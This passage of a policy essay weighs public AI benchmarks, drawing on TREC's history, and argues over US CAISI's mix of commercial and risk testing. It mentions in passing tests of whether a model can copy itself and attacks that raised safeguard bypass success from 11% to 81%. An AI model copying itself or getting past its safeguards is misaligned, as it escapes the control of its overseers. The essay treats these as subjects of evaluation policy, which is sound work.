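Testers also need good graders. A language model can check whether an answer says "pantry", but it may accept a plausible laboratory procedure with a fatal mistake. If the grader and the tested model share a misconception, the grader will count the error as a success. Specialists can check a sample of the grader's decisions, but they are expensive and slower than the software.

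Inspect's library is also public, so developers may have trained on its questions and agents may look up the answers. One version of a software benchmark in the library blocks access to GitHub to prevent such lookups. Fixed attacks go out of date. When CAISI and UK AISI wrote new attacks for one model, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. CAISI relies partly on agreements with outside groups for private benchmarks.

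The public dataset for a mathematics benchmark in *Inspect Evals*, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation library, was taken down after a copyright complaint, according to the benchmark's page in the library.

Elicitation takes more effort than running a standard solver. One set of tests in the library measures whether a model can set up copies of itself, and includes a mode where an expert picks the best of several attempts. This gives a better idea of the model's potential than a single unaided run, but it requires an expert. Testers also depend on developers for versions of the model without safeguards.

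UK AISI acknowledges part of the gap. It published the playbook because large-scale evaluation also needs places to run untrusted code, records of calls to model providers, and computing power. The playbook should save a new institute a lot of engineering work, but it does not provide the biologists or the access.

### Do shared tools help developers too?

Developers can use evaluation tools to improve their models. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times and adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. An Inspect evaluation already provides the tasks, environment and automatic score this requires. The catalogue describes three entries as suitable for training as well as testing: LiteCoder-RL, SETA-Env and Reasoning Gym, all of which come through Meridian Labs' package.

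The effect on the largest developers is probably small, because they can pay for their own tools and the training tasks were already public. Smaller developers gain more, as do the independent evaluators and governments for whom UK AISI built the software. The worry is stronger for hard, realistic tasks, especially in hacking, where good automatic scoring could help a developer train a model to carry out attacks. UK AISI could limit that risk by keeping its most demanding tests private while leaving the framework open. The Last Ones is not in the catalogue, which suggests that UK AISI already does this to some extent.

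## Has public evaluation made AI more capable?

The worry that a good test could help a developer build a more dangerous model depends on the broader claim that public testing speeds up progress. The best evidence for that claim comes from speech recognition and text search, where NIST has scored public contests for decades.

### From demonstrations to scores

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for much of the early work on AI. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history of language processing, remember DARPA's grants as "patient money" that came with no required results. Laboratories presented their work in small demonstrations, which made it hard to tell whether one group's system was better than another's.

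In the late 1980s DARPA adopted the common task method, in which many teams work on the same task and data and a neutral body scores them. This shifted attention from grand claims about general intelligence to concrete problems, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Bill Highleyman had set out many of the principles in a 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, but DARPA had the money and authority to make them standard practice.

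DARPA's speech teams met in San Diego in March 1987, with participants from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Texas Instruments, Dragon Systems and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). According to DARPA's record of the meeting, performance evaluation and the need for databases would get considerable attention. The teams then used one shared set of recordings, called Resource Management, for about five years. NIST had no speech product to sell, which made it easier for competitors to accept its scores.

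The method gave a funder a number that showed whether its grants were producing progress. Researchers could also score their own systems between official tests and keep any change that helped, which is called hill climbing. *More than Marketing?* (2024) links this practice to faster progress in speech recognition, and adds that clear goals and tasks made the field easier for newcomers to enter.

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate:

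word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

The reference is a person's correct transcript. Suppose it reads "the ship left the harbour at noon" and the system writes "the sheep left harbour at the noon". The system has replaced one word, dropped one and added one, so its error rate is 3/7, or 43%. The measure is easy to compute and leaves little room for argument, but it counts all words equally, so dropping "not" from an order is scored the same as dropping "the".

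### How TREC builds a test

Around 1990 DARPA asked Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, to help build a large document collection for its text-processing programme. She suggested releasing the collection to everyone and holding a workshop to compare search techniques. The first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) followed in 1992. It used about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest test collection in common use before then (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*).

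In *The Text REtrieval Conferences (TRECs)*, Voorhees and Harman describe the main task in the late 1990s. NIST gave each team 50 new topics and about two gigabytes of text, which held more than half a million documents. One early topic asked for documents about government aid to the aircraft maker Airbus or a trade dispute over that aid. Each team's software returned a ranked list of documents for every topic.

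Nobody could read half a million documents for each of 50 topics, so NIST used pooling. It merged the top 100 documents from every submitted list and removed the duplicates. The person who had written the topic then judged whether each document in the pool was relevant, reading about 1,500 documents per topic, or roughly 0.3% of the collection. The scoring treats all other documents as irrelevant.

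A common score is average precision. For each relevant document the system finds, the software calculates what share of the list down to that point is relevant. It adds these shares and divides by the total number of relevant documents. If a topic has four relevant documents and a system ranks two of them first and third but misses the others, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42.

NIST published the documents, topics and judgements, so anyone could test a new system on them later. Such tests are fair only if the pool contains nearly all the relevant documents. Otherwise, a system with an unusual method would lose points for finding relevant documents that no earlier system had found. NIST and the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology each checked the pools and found them adequate for most topics, though topics with many relevant documents probably had more that nobody had found. The Melbourne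 study also showed that the judgements were fair to systems that had not contributed to the pool. NIST also had several people judge the same documents. They disagreed on some, but the comparison between systems stayed stable.

Search improved quickly in TREC's first years. Scores from different years are not comparable because the topics became harder, but Cornell University kept the versions of its SMART search engine entered in each of the first seven conferences and ran all seven on all seven sets of topics. On every set, the 1998 version did markedly better than the 1992 one. Voorhees and Harman conclude that retrieval effectiveness roughly doubled. For example, an engine that put three relevant documents in its top ten in 1992 would find six by 1998. The experiment covers only one engine, though they report that other systems performed comparably.

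### What was TREC worth?

In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a non-profit research institute, to estimate TREC's economic value. Rowe and colleagues compared the real world with a hypothetical one in which TREC had never existed. They first asked researchers what costs TREC had saved them, but people found this too hard to answer. They then turned to contingent valuation, which economists use to value things that aren't sold, such as clean air.

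The online survey asked each respondent whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount of value to their organisation, then raised or lowered the amount depending on the answer. The software calculated the amounts as follows:

amount = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is a data provider's yearly membership fee, about $200,000 for a company. N is the number of search researchers, R is the share of them the respondent could speak for, V is the yearly cost of one researcher (about $146,000), and P is a percentage that started at 50%. X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. A company with ten researchers and ten years of use would first be shown about $9.3 million. Answering "no" would lower the amount to $5.7 million, and answering "yes" would raise it to $12.2 million.

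| 1991 to 2009, in 2009 dollars | Survey respondents only | Extended to other US organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $105.1M | $153.0M |
| Costs | $30.0M | $30.0M |
| Benefits per dollar of cost, discounted at 7% a year | $3.35 | $5.07 |
| The same, undiscounted | $3.50 | $5.10 |
| Undiscounted, if support cost $41.7M | $2.50 | $3.60 |

The last row is there because the study gives two figures for the cost of supporting TREC, $29.0 million in its tables and $41.7 million in its text. The lower figure is probably right, since Link, Rowe and Wood (2011), three of the study's four researchers, also put public support at about $29 million. The programme passes with either figure.

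The benefits are much less certain than the costs. The survey went out through mailing lists for TREC and for search researchers, so people who valued TREC were the most likely to answer, and Rowe and colleagues concede that their sample was "somewhat biased". Of 404 respondents, 93 said they worked for American organisations. At most 28 people, all at companies, supplied 86% of the reported benefits. The companies' annual total also jumps by $5.3 million between 1997 and 1998, which suggests that one or two large answers account for much of the total. Rowe and colleagues also acknowledge that the first amount shown can pull later answers towards it. A respondent with no clear idea of TREC's value who saw $9.3 million might well settle on a figure near it.

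The study also left out the time researchers spent taking part, on the grounds that they would have been doing research anyway. If 25 American groups each spent three months of one researcher's time a year, that would add about $0.9 million to an average yearly cost of $1.5 million. Even with this added cost and the higher support figure, respondents' own benefits would be about 1.8 times the costs.

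The dollar figures understate TREC's benefits in some respects, because they exclude everyone who uses a search engine. Respondents thought that web search met a given need about twice as fast in 2009 as in 1999, and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. If those guesses are right, TREC saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours. Rowe and colleagues were right to leave these hours out of the total, because nobody can divide the credit for ten years of progress so precisely.

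Most companies in the study said they had estimated what they would have had to spend to reach the same quality on the same schedule without TREC, which implies that they would have built equally good search engines anyway and paid more for them. University researchers mostly said they would have wasted time on poor data and on ideas that others had already found not to work. The study is therefore better evidence that TREC saved money and time than that it produced search engines which would not otherwise exist. One exception is the search company Inktomi, whose founder built its engine on a formula that a Berkeley researcher had published at TREC.

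### Did the tests cause the progress?

TREC introduced a test collection about 60 times larger than any then in common use, so it is hard to separate the effect of its scoring from that of its data. Among survey respondents who used each resource, 85% called the test collections very important to their research, 82% the evaluation methods, and only 55% the workshops. Researchers may have needed the data and evaluation methods more than the workshops.

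Computing power also grew quickly. Cornell ran old and new versions of SMART on the same topics, which showed that the gains came from changes to the software, but faster machines may have made some of those changes practical. Funding also influenced progress, because people work hard to raise scores when grants depend on them. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* said that DARPA had once funded wild ideas that just might work, but demanded metrics under Anthony Tether, who became its director in 2001. The money may explain as much of the progress as the tests do. Other interviewees saw benchmarks as a way to keep track of a field that had grown too large for personal contacts, so benchmarks are partly a result of progress.

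TREC's later history is the best check on the causal claim, because the test collections stayed available while progress on them stopped. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues examined search papers from 1998 to 2008. Many claimed significant improvements, but the papers showed no overall gain on the collections from TREC's main task. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues reviewed 109 papers that had used one TREC collection from 2004. The best score, an average precision of 0.369, dated from 2009. Only six of the papers beat the best system from the original 2004 contest, which had scored 0.333.

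Researchers could report gains every year without making progress because they chose which systems to compare theirs with. A third of the papers used a comparison system that was worse than the median entry in 2004. Yang and colleagues also added five neural ranking models, then the fashionable approach, to a well-tuned older method, and only one improved it significantly. Their survey ended in early 2019, before most work on search with large language models, so it doesn't show whether progress has since resumed.

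A public test collection is evidently not enough to drive progress. Scores rose while NIST was setting new topics and judging everyone together each year, which suggests that the yearly contest mattered more. After 1999 NIST replaced the main task with specialised ones, and researchers reused the old collections and reported their own results. Lin (2018), a search researcher, draws a similar contrast between search and language processing, where each paper repeats the earlier results on a dataset and reviewers would be unlikely to accept a comparison with a few hand-picked rivals.

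The timing may also reflect that the easy improvements had run out, which would give the contest less credit. Some researchers date the plateau to 1994, when the yearly contest was still running, and argue that ranking by word statistics was already close to human performance. I would give the contest more credit if scores had stopped rising only when it ended, but the evidence on that is mixed.

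### A contest without a government scorer

In image recognition, a public test influenced AI research without NIST. Academic researchers ran the ImageNet challenge from 2010 to 2017, using about a million pictures sorted into 1,000 classes. It became a showcase for deep learning, the approach behind today's language models, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a set of interviews, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that many researchers looked down on deep learning until it produced striking results on a test they all understood. He thinks its acceptance might have taken many more years without such tests.

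In Wilson's account, ImageNet helped persuade sceptics of an existing method by giving them a result they could not easily dismiss. Kyunghyun Cho, in the same interviews, sees nothing special about academic benchmarks. We cannot know how the 2010s would have gone without ImageNet, but Wilson's account fits the sequence of events and does not depend on the test making research cheaper.

Benchmarks may also have influenced which kind of AI became dominant. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews the argument that benchmarks suit deep learning because developers can reliably raise its scores by scaling up, while several rival methods faded after about 2014. If that is right, public tests helped steer research towards the systems that governments now test for dangerous capabilities.

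Higher scores do not always mean a more useful system. The speech teams worked on Resource Management for five years without addressing hard problems, and Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development* presents that task's successor as a way to study unlimited vocabulary, natural grammar and spontaneous speech. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the field judges research, cites findings that the winner often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method, and that random variation between training runs can be much larger than the reported gains.

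### What a public benchmark adds now

TREC provided large test collections, which few companies tried to build because they were expensive and a company could not keep all the benefits. NIST's *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology* still argues that a small public outlay benefits far more people than those who take part. But Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC's influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies in size.

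The same is probably true of general AI skills today. Developers have private tests of mathematics and programming that they can run as often as they like, and they have strong commercial reasons to improve, so another benchmark from NIST would add little. A public test is more likely to matter in a neglected field, such as the analysis of quantum-dot images in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, where developers may never have tested their models.

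Some dangerous skills are neglected too. Companies have little commercial reason to measure how well a model plans the release of a pathogen, so a government test might be the first good one. If the government published that test with answers and automatic scoring, it would also be the first good environment for training models in the skill. Some tasks in Inspect's library are already suitable for training.

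The makers of a public test cannot control how people use it. In the TREC survey, 47% of respondents had used the collections for tasks that TREC never studied. Most of those uses were surely harmless. A large developer is unlikely to deliberately train a model to make weapons, but someone fine-tuning a downloaded model might.

### What hidden tests cost

The usual way to keep evaluations from helping developers make their models more capable is to keep the test items secret, as in the AI Technology Evaluation, and to limit how often each developer may submit a model. This removes most of that help, but it also leaves outsiders with less to check.

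| What the testers release | Help to someone training a model | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, answers and scoring code | Unlimited practice | Nearly everything, as at TREC |
| Tasks without answers | Practice without a reliable score | Whether the tasks are clear and realistic |
| Scores on hidden tasks | Little, unless developers can submit many versions | Whether published scores are consistent |
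| Nothing | None | Nothing |

TREC shows the value of this scrutiny. The Melbourne researchers could check NIST's pooling because they had the judgements, and Yang and colleagues could expose weak comparisons because everyone had used the same public collection. If NIST had kept the collections secret, a decade of papers claiming better search engines would have been much harder to challenge. A hidden test of dangerous skills could have more harmful errors, such as marking correct answers as wrong and making a capable model look safe.

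Testers can recover some of the scrutiny lost to secrecy. They can have a second group of experts mark the same answers, as NIST did with its relevance judgements, and publish how often the two groups disagree and whether the ranking of models changes. They can let cleared outsiders inspect the tasks. They can also publish old tasks, much as NIST released each year's TREC judgements some months after the workshop. Publishing a hacking task is safe once nearly everyone has repaired the software. A correct answer about growing a dangerous virus stays dangerous, so the biology questions may never be published, which strengthens the case for paying a second institute to check them.

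## Does commercial measurement make later risk testing possible?

Researchers used TREC's test collections for many tasks that NIST had never studied. Some supporters of NIST's AI work expect its commercial measurement to be just as reusable, so that the people, software and contacts that now serve companies will be ready when officials need to test for catastrophic dangers. If they are right, NIST's spending on commercial measurement will also protect the public later.

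### The argument and who makes it

Few people make the whole argument, but several organisations make parts of it. IFP expects engineers who build a first set of tests to move on to other priorities later. In May 2026 NIST presented closer collaboration with industry as the way for CAISI to test models before release. Scale AI told FedScoop that DualChem, its chemistry benchmark with CAISI, could be a "blueprint" for other subjects. Carvao's newsletter essay *From safety to secure innovation* quotes the US institute's founding vision, which held that AI safety depends on science and that the science lacked standard metrics and mature tests.

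Other supporters stress industry relationships and political support. House Science Committee Republicans say their bill to put the centre into law, H.R. 9363, would strengthen voluntary collaboration with industry to identify security risks. MacKenzie reports that when the Commerce Department renamed the institute in 2025, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited its survival to support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. Carson later said the 2026 spending on AI research "plants a seed that will grow a forest".

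Proponents claim that commercial work builds skilled staff, statistical methods, software, access to models, trust with developers, and political support that outlasts an election. These take years to build, and a government that waits for a dangerous model has to build them in a hurry. According to IFP, after the release of Claude Mythos in spring 2026, the White House hastily set up a task force, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting, and the cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to the model weeks later. Commercial tests also let staff practise safely. For example, a statistician can learn to separate a real difference from chance on mathematics questions before seeing any about nerve agents.

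The argument holds only if the commercial work came first and the risk testing needed it. Shared tools are not enough.

### Statistics, software and staff

Statistics is the clearest case of a shared method. CAISI uses a statistical model of capability and difficulty to rank Chinese and American systems, and testers could use the same model on questions about viruses. Hidden test data are also useful for both kinds of testing. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the DualChem team made sure that no model had seen its questions. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation also relies on exclusive data. But NIST launched that programme less than three months before DualChem came out, so it can't have helped make DualChem possible. Statisticians also had the capability model long before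 anyone tested chatbots. NIST usefully adapted it and explained it to testers, but a risk-testing centre could have done the same.

With software, risk testing has mostly helped commercial measurement, rather than the reverse. UK AISI built Inspect for safety testing, and most of the ready-made tests in its library are now general benchmarks that any company can run. NIST's Dioptra, which is closer to a tool for purchasing and compliance, has few visible users. The British example suggests that money for risk testing can also pay for commercial tools.

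The staffing record also counts against the idea that commercial measurement makes later risk testing possible. UK AISI recruited more than 100 technical staff for a mission centred on security risks, and its leaders included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. NIST left a quarter of its 2025 AI funding uncommitted, probably in part because it could not fill its posts. Higher pay would help NIST recruit, but a commercial mission alone does not seem to attract people.

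It may also become harder for the centre to share staff between commercial measurement and risk testing. H.R. 9363 would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. According to Roll Call, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. Under a cap, an expert who writes interoperability standards takes a place that a cyber or biology specialist could have filled. Without a cap, commercial work could bring in extra people, as its supporters expect.

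### Access and trust

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models in August 2024, ten months before it got its innovation mandate. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had described a vision centred on reducing model risks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The institute therefore did not win its first agreements by offering commercial services.

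Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, under the new mandate, which fits the argument better. But Fortune (2026) reported that month that worry about Mythos's cyber skills was pushing the administration towards oversight of advanced models, so the companies may have signed because they expected the government to ask for more. UK AISI also has agreements with the major developers, though it was not told to act as industry's main contact in government, as CAISI was. The American record supports the weaker claim that a business-friendly mandate did not drive developers away.

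The chemistry benchmark is the best example of commercial skill being used to build a risk test. It was published 20 months after Scale and the institute announced their partnership. However, that announcement came in February 2025, before the new mandate, and Fenkell traces the idea to Scale's contact with the original institute. The government contributed its knowledge of the risks, and Scale contributed its skill at building tests, which it had gained by selling services to companies and governments, not from one of NIST's commercial programmes. A government may therefore be able to buy commercial testing skill when it needs it.

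Gaining developers' trust can also make other people trust a centre less. *From Safety to Security*, an article in Tech Policy Press, analyses 10,068 public comments on the AI Action Plan. It classes 41% of submissions from the largest technology companies as favouring faster AI development, while nearly 94% of civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety. A centre that sees itself mainly as industry's partner may have few defenders elsewhere when it publishes a result that a developer dislikes.

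### Did the new mandate save the centre?

Supporters have the most evidence for their claim about political durability. In February 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was targeting probationary employees, who are easier to dismiss. Axios (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were probationary because it was so new. Four months later the institute had a new name and an innovation mandate, and kept its tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks. In April 2026 the administration requested $27 million for the institute while proposing to cut NIST as a whole by 54%. Officials prepared that request before the release of Mythos, so alarm about it doesn't explain the increase.

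Events at NIST suggest that work explicitly about misuse is more easily disrupted than general measurement work. NIST's draft guidance on misuse stalled after the change of government, while its guidance on benchmarks and statistics moved ahead. The consortium's chemical and biological group also stopped meeting, but NIST restarted it in May 2026, which is easier to do when the surrounding organisation still exists.

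Even so, the innovation mandate may not be why the centre survived. Obernolte had planned to rename the institute before the cuts threatened it. According to MeriTalk, his effort to put the centre into law builds on the recommendations of a bipartisan task force from the previous Congress. The June 2025 mandate added both commercial and national security language, and either could have protected the centre. UK AISI survived a change of governing party in 2024 and later put "security" in its new name.

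The centre's survival also matters less if it cannot do its job. CAISI had a commercial mandate in 2026, but it still lost two directors and stopped publishing assessments of models that year.

The value of durability depends on how much risk testing a mixed centre does. Suppose Congress can give $20 million a year either to a centre that only tests for dangers or to a mixed centre that spends 40% of its money on them. If the mixed centre has a 90% chance of surviving the next change of government, its expected spending on danger afterwards is:

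0.9 × 0.4 × $20M = $7.2M

The risk-only centre does better if its chance of survival is above 36% ($7.2M ÷ $20M). If commercial work persuades Congress to double the mixed centre's budget to $40 million, the break-even chance rises to 72%. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that unless commercial work enlarges the budget as well as protecting it, the mixed centre is better only when the risk-only centre is very unlikely to survive.

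### Where the most dangerous tests went

The government has mostly set up its most sensitive AI tests outside NIST. Executive Order 14409 put the NSA's director in charge of decisions about its classified cyber benchmark, and nuclear-related tests of Claude began under the agency that runs the weapons laboratories. Both efforts relied on secret knowledge and cleared staff, and neither grew out of NIST's commercial measurement.

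Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to go further in that direction. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release and again after substantial changes (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but the NSA would do the reviews, including in biology and chemistry, where CAISI already has a mandate. Gottheimer says private testers lack the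 capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

Defenders of CAISI can plausibly argue that rivalry between officials shaped the June order and that a centre with $10 million was too small to compete. More money might change who gets the work. But the government's choices are also what one would expect if secret expertise is the scarcest thing risk testing needs, and ranking software tools for companies does little to build that expertise.

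### Objections and replies

One objection is that "later" may come too late. Suppose a centre spends its first two years on commercial measurement, and that this makes its risk testing more productive afterwards. Over a period of H years, a delay of T years pays off only if productivity rises by at least:

T / (H − T)

If T is two years, the gain must be 67% over a five-year period and 25% over ten. Even these figures are too low, because the formula values a test in the fifth year as much as one in the first. By the British estimate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, which would make it about 28 times as long after two years.

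Supporters can reply that CAISI never had to put off risk testing, since it measures cyber skills while it works on standards. That weakens the objection about delay but strengthens the objection that standards work diverts staff, because both jobs then compete for the same people every year. IFP partly concedes this in its plan, which assigns few staff to general capability tests.

The hardest parts of risk testing are the least likely to transfer from commercial benchmarking. Threat models come from people who know how attackers work, and testers don't learn that by running mathematics benchmarks. Elicitation transfers better, because the habits testers learn on ordinary programming tasks also help in a hacking test. But a tester with no training in biology may not notice that a better prompt has produced a dangerous protocol.

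Commercial work also gives developers more say over what the government measures, though the evidence that they have captured NIST's consortium is weak. NIST needs their knowledge, which is a good reason to consult them about software and formats but a much weaker reason to let them help decide which dangers the government looks for.

The reply that risk testing alone is easy to cut deserves the most weight because it is based on the events of 2025. Britain is the main counterexample, though an imperfect one. Its government planned to cut UK AISI's budget but then raised it, and ministers defended the money partly as good for growth. The institute therefore had a commercial justification even though it tested for risks. The United States may do better to follow this example, since a risk-testing centre can argue that safety helps adoption without spending half its time on adoption.

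### What each side should expect from the next two budgets

Congress has not yet settled the fiscal 2027 budget, and the president's 2028 request is due in 2027. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators want modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science, while the House committee backed cuts of 20% and 17%, respectively. The Senate proposal would give NIST $1.1 billion and lists AI among the uses, but the summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives no amount for CAISI.

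The two sides ought to expect different things.

| | If commercial work enables risk testing | If it mainly displaces risk testing |
|---|---|---|
| Final 2027 budget | CAISI gets much of the requested $27M, and members of both parties cite competitiveness | CAISI stays near $10M, or new money comes with more commercial duties |
| Use of the 2027 money | New staff work on cyber, chemistry or biology, using tools from NIST's other programmes | New staff mostly write standards and compare American models with Chinese ones |
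| 2028 request | More money for dangerous-capability tests, which build on earlier general work | Growth goes to standards and adoption, while the NSA and Energy Department get the risk tests |

The enabling argument would be hard to defend if CAISI received its budget increase but, by the end of fiscal 2028, had produced no new chemical or biological test and led no developer to change a safeguard. It would also be weaker if Congress funded dangerous-capability work generously at the NSA while keeping CAISI's budget flat, because the commercial work would then have brought neither the money nor the tests. The displacement argument would be hard to defend if staff hired for general measurement visibly moved to dangerous-capability tests, or if the number of those tests grew faster than CAISI's total budget.

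Some budget outcomes would provide little evidence either way. A stopgap for the whole year would hold CAISI's funding near its 2026 level, whatever Congress thinks of the centre. A large increase after another alarming model would show that fear raises budgets, which both sides already accept. Outsiders would also need to see what CAISI does with its money, but it has stopped publishing the assessments that would show them.

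### Protected money for dangerous capabilities

Under a mixed design, NIST's general AI budget would pay for statistics, software, transcript analysis and ways of keeping test data hidden, which are useful for both commercial measurement and risk testing. Tests of whether AI can help with cyber-attacks or with biological or chemical weapons don't carry over in this way, so they would have their own guaranteed funding.

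Federal Budget IQ reports that for 2026 Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for CAISI. Congress could instead require CAISI to spend at least 40% of its money on dangerous-capability tests. If CAISI received the $27 million requested, that would protect $10.8 million. At its present budget of $10 million, it would protect only $4 million, enough for about 11 people at IFP's assumed cost, with nothing left for computing. The requirement would therefore work only with a larger budget.

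The law would need to define which tests qualify for the protected fund. Otherwise, CAISI could charge an ordinary comparison with Chinese models to the fund because it included a few hacking questions. A workable rule would cover only tests that are based on a described threat, designed to draw out the model's best performance, and reported to an agency that can respond. The money should also remain available for several years, because NIST has struggled to spend its AI funds on time. IFP suggests drawing on the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically amounts to tens of millions of dollars a year. That would suit one-time costs such as building a practice network, but not permanent salaries.

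Some of the protected money should go to other agencies. The Energy Department has the nuclear specialists, so it could supply the questions while CAISI supplies the statistics and software. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar split for the classified cyber benchmark, with outside research centres checking the work.

The main weakness of a separate line is that a hostile administration could find and cut it more easily than risk tests inside a general programme. Keeping it as a minimum within CAISI's larger budget would protect it somewhat, because the companies and lawmakers who want the standards would defend the same appropriation. A minimum would not force an administration to spend the money well, so Congress would also need a yearly account of which tests the fund had paid for.

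H.R. 9363 is the obvious place for such a rule. The bill would require the Commerce Department to set up the renamed centre within 60 days of becoming law, according to text published by House Science Committee Republicans. Obernolte expects to have a better idea of how much money the centre needs by the time the bill is ready for a full House vote, so there is time to decide what share to reserve for measuring dangerous capabilities.
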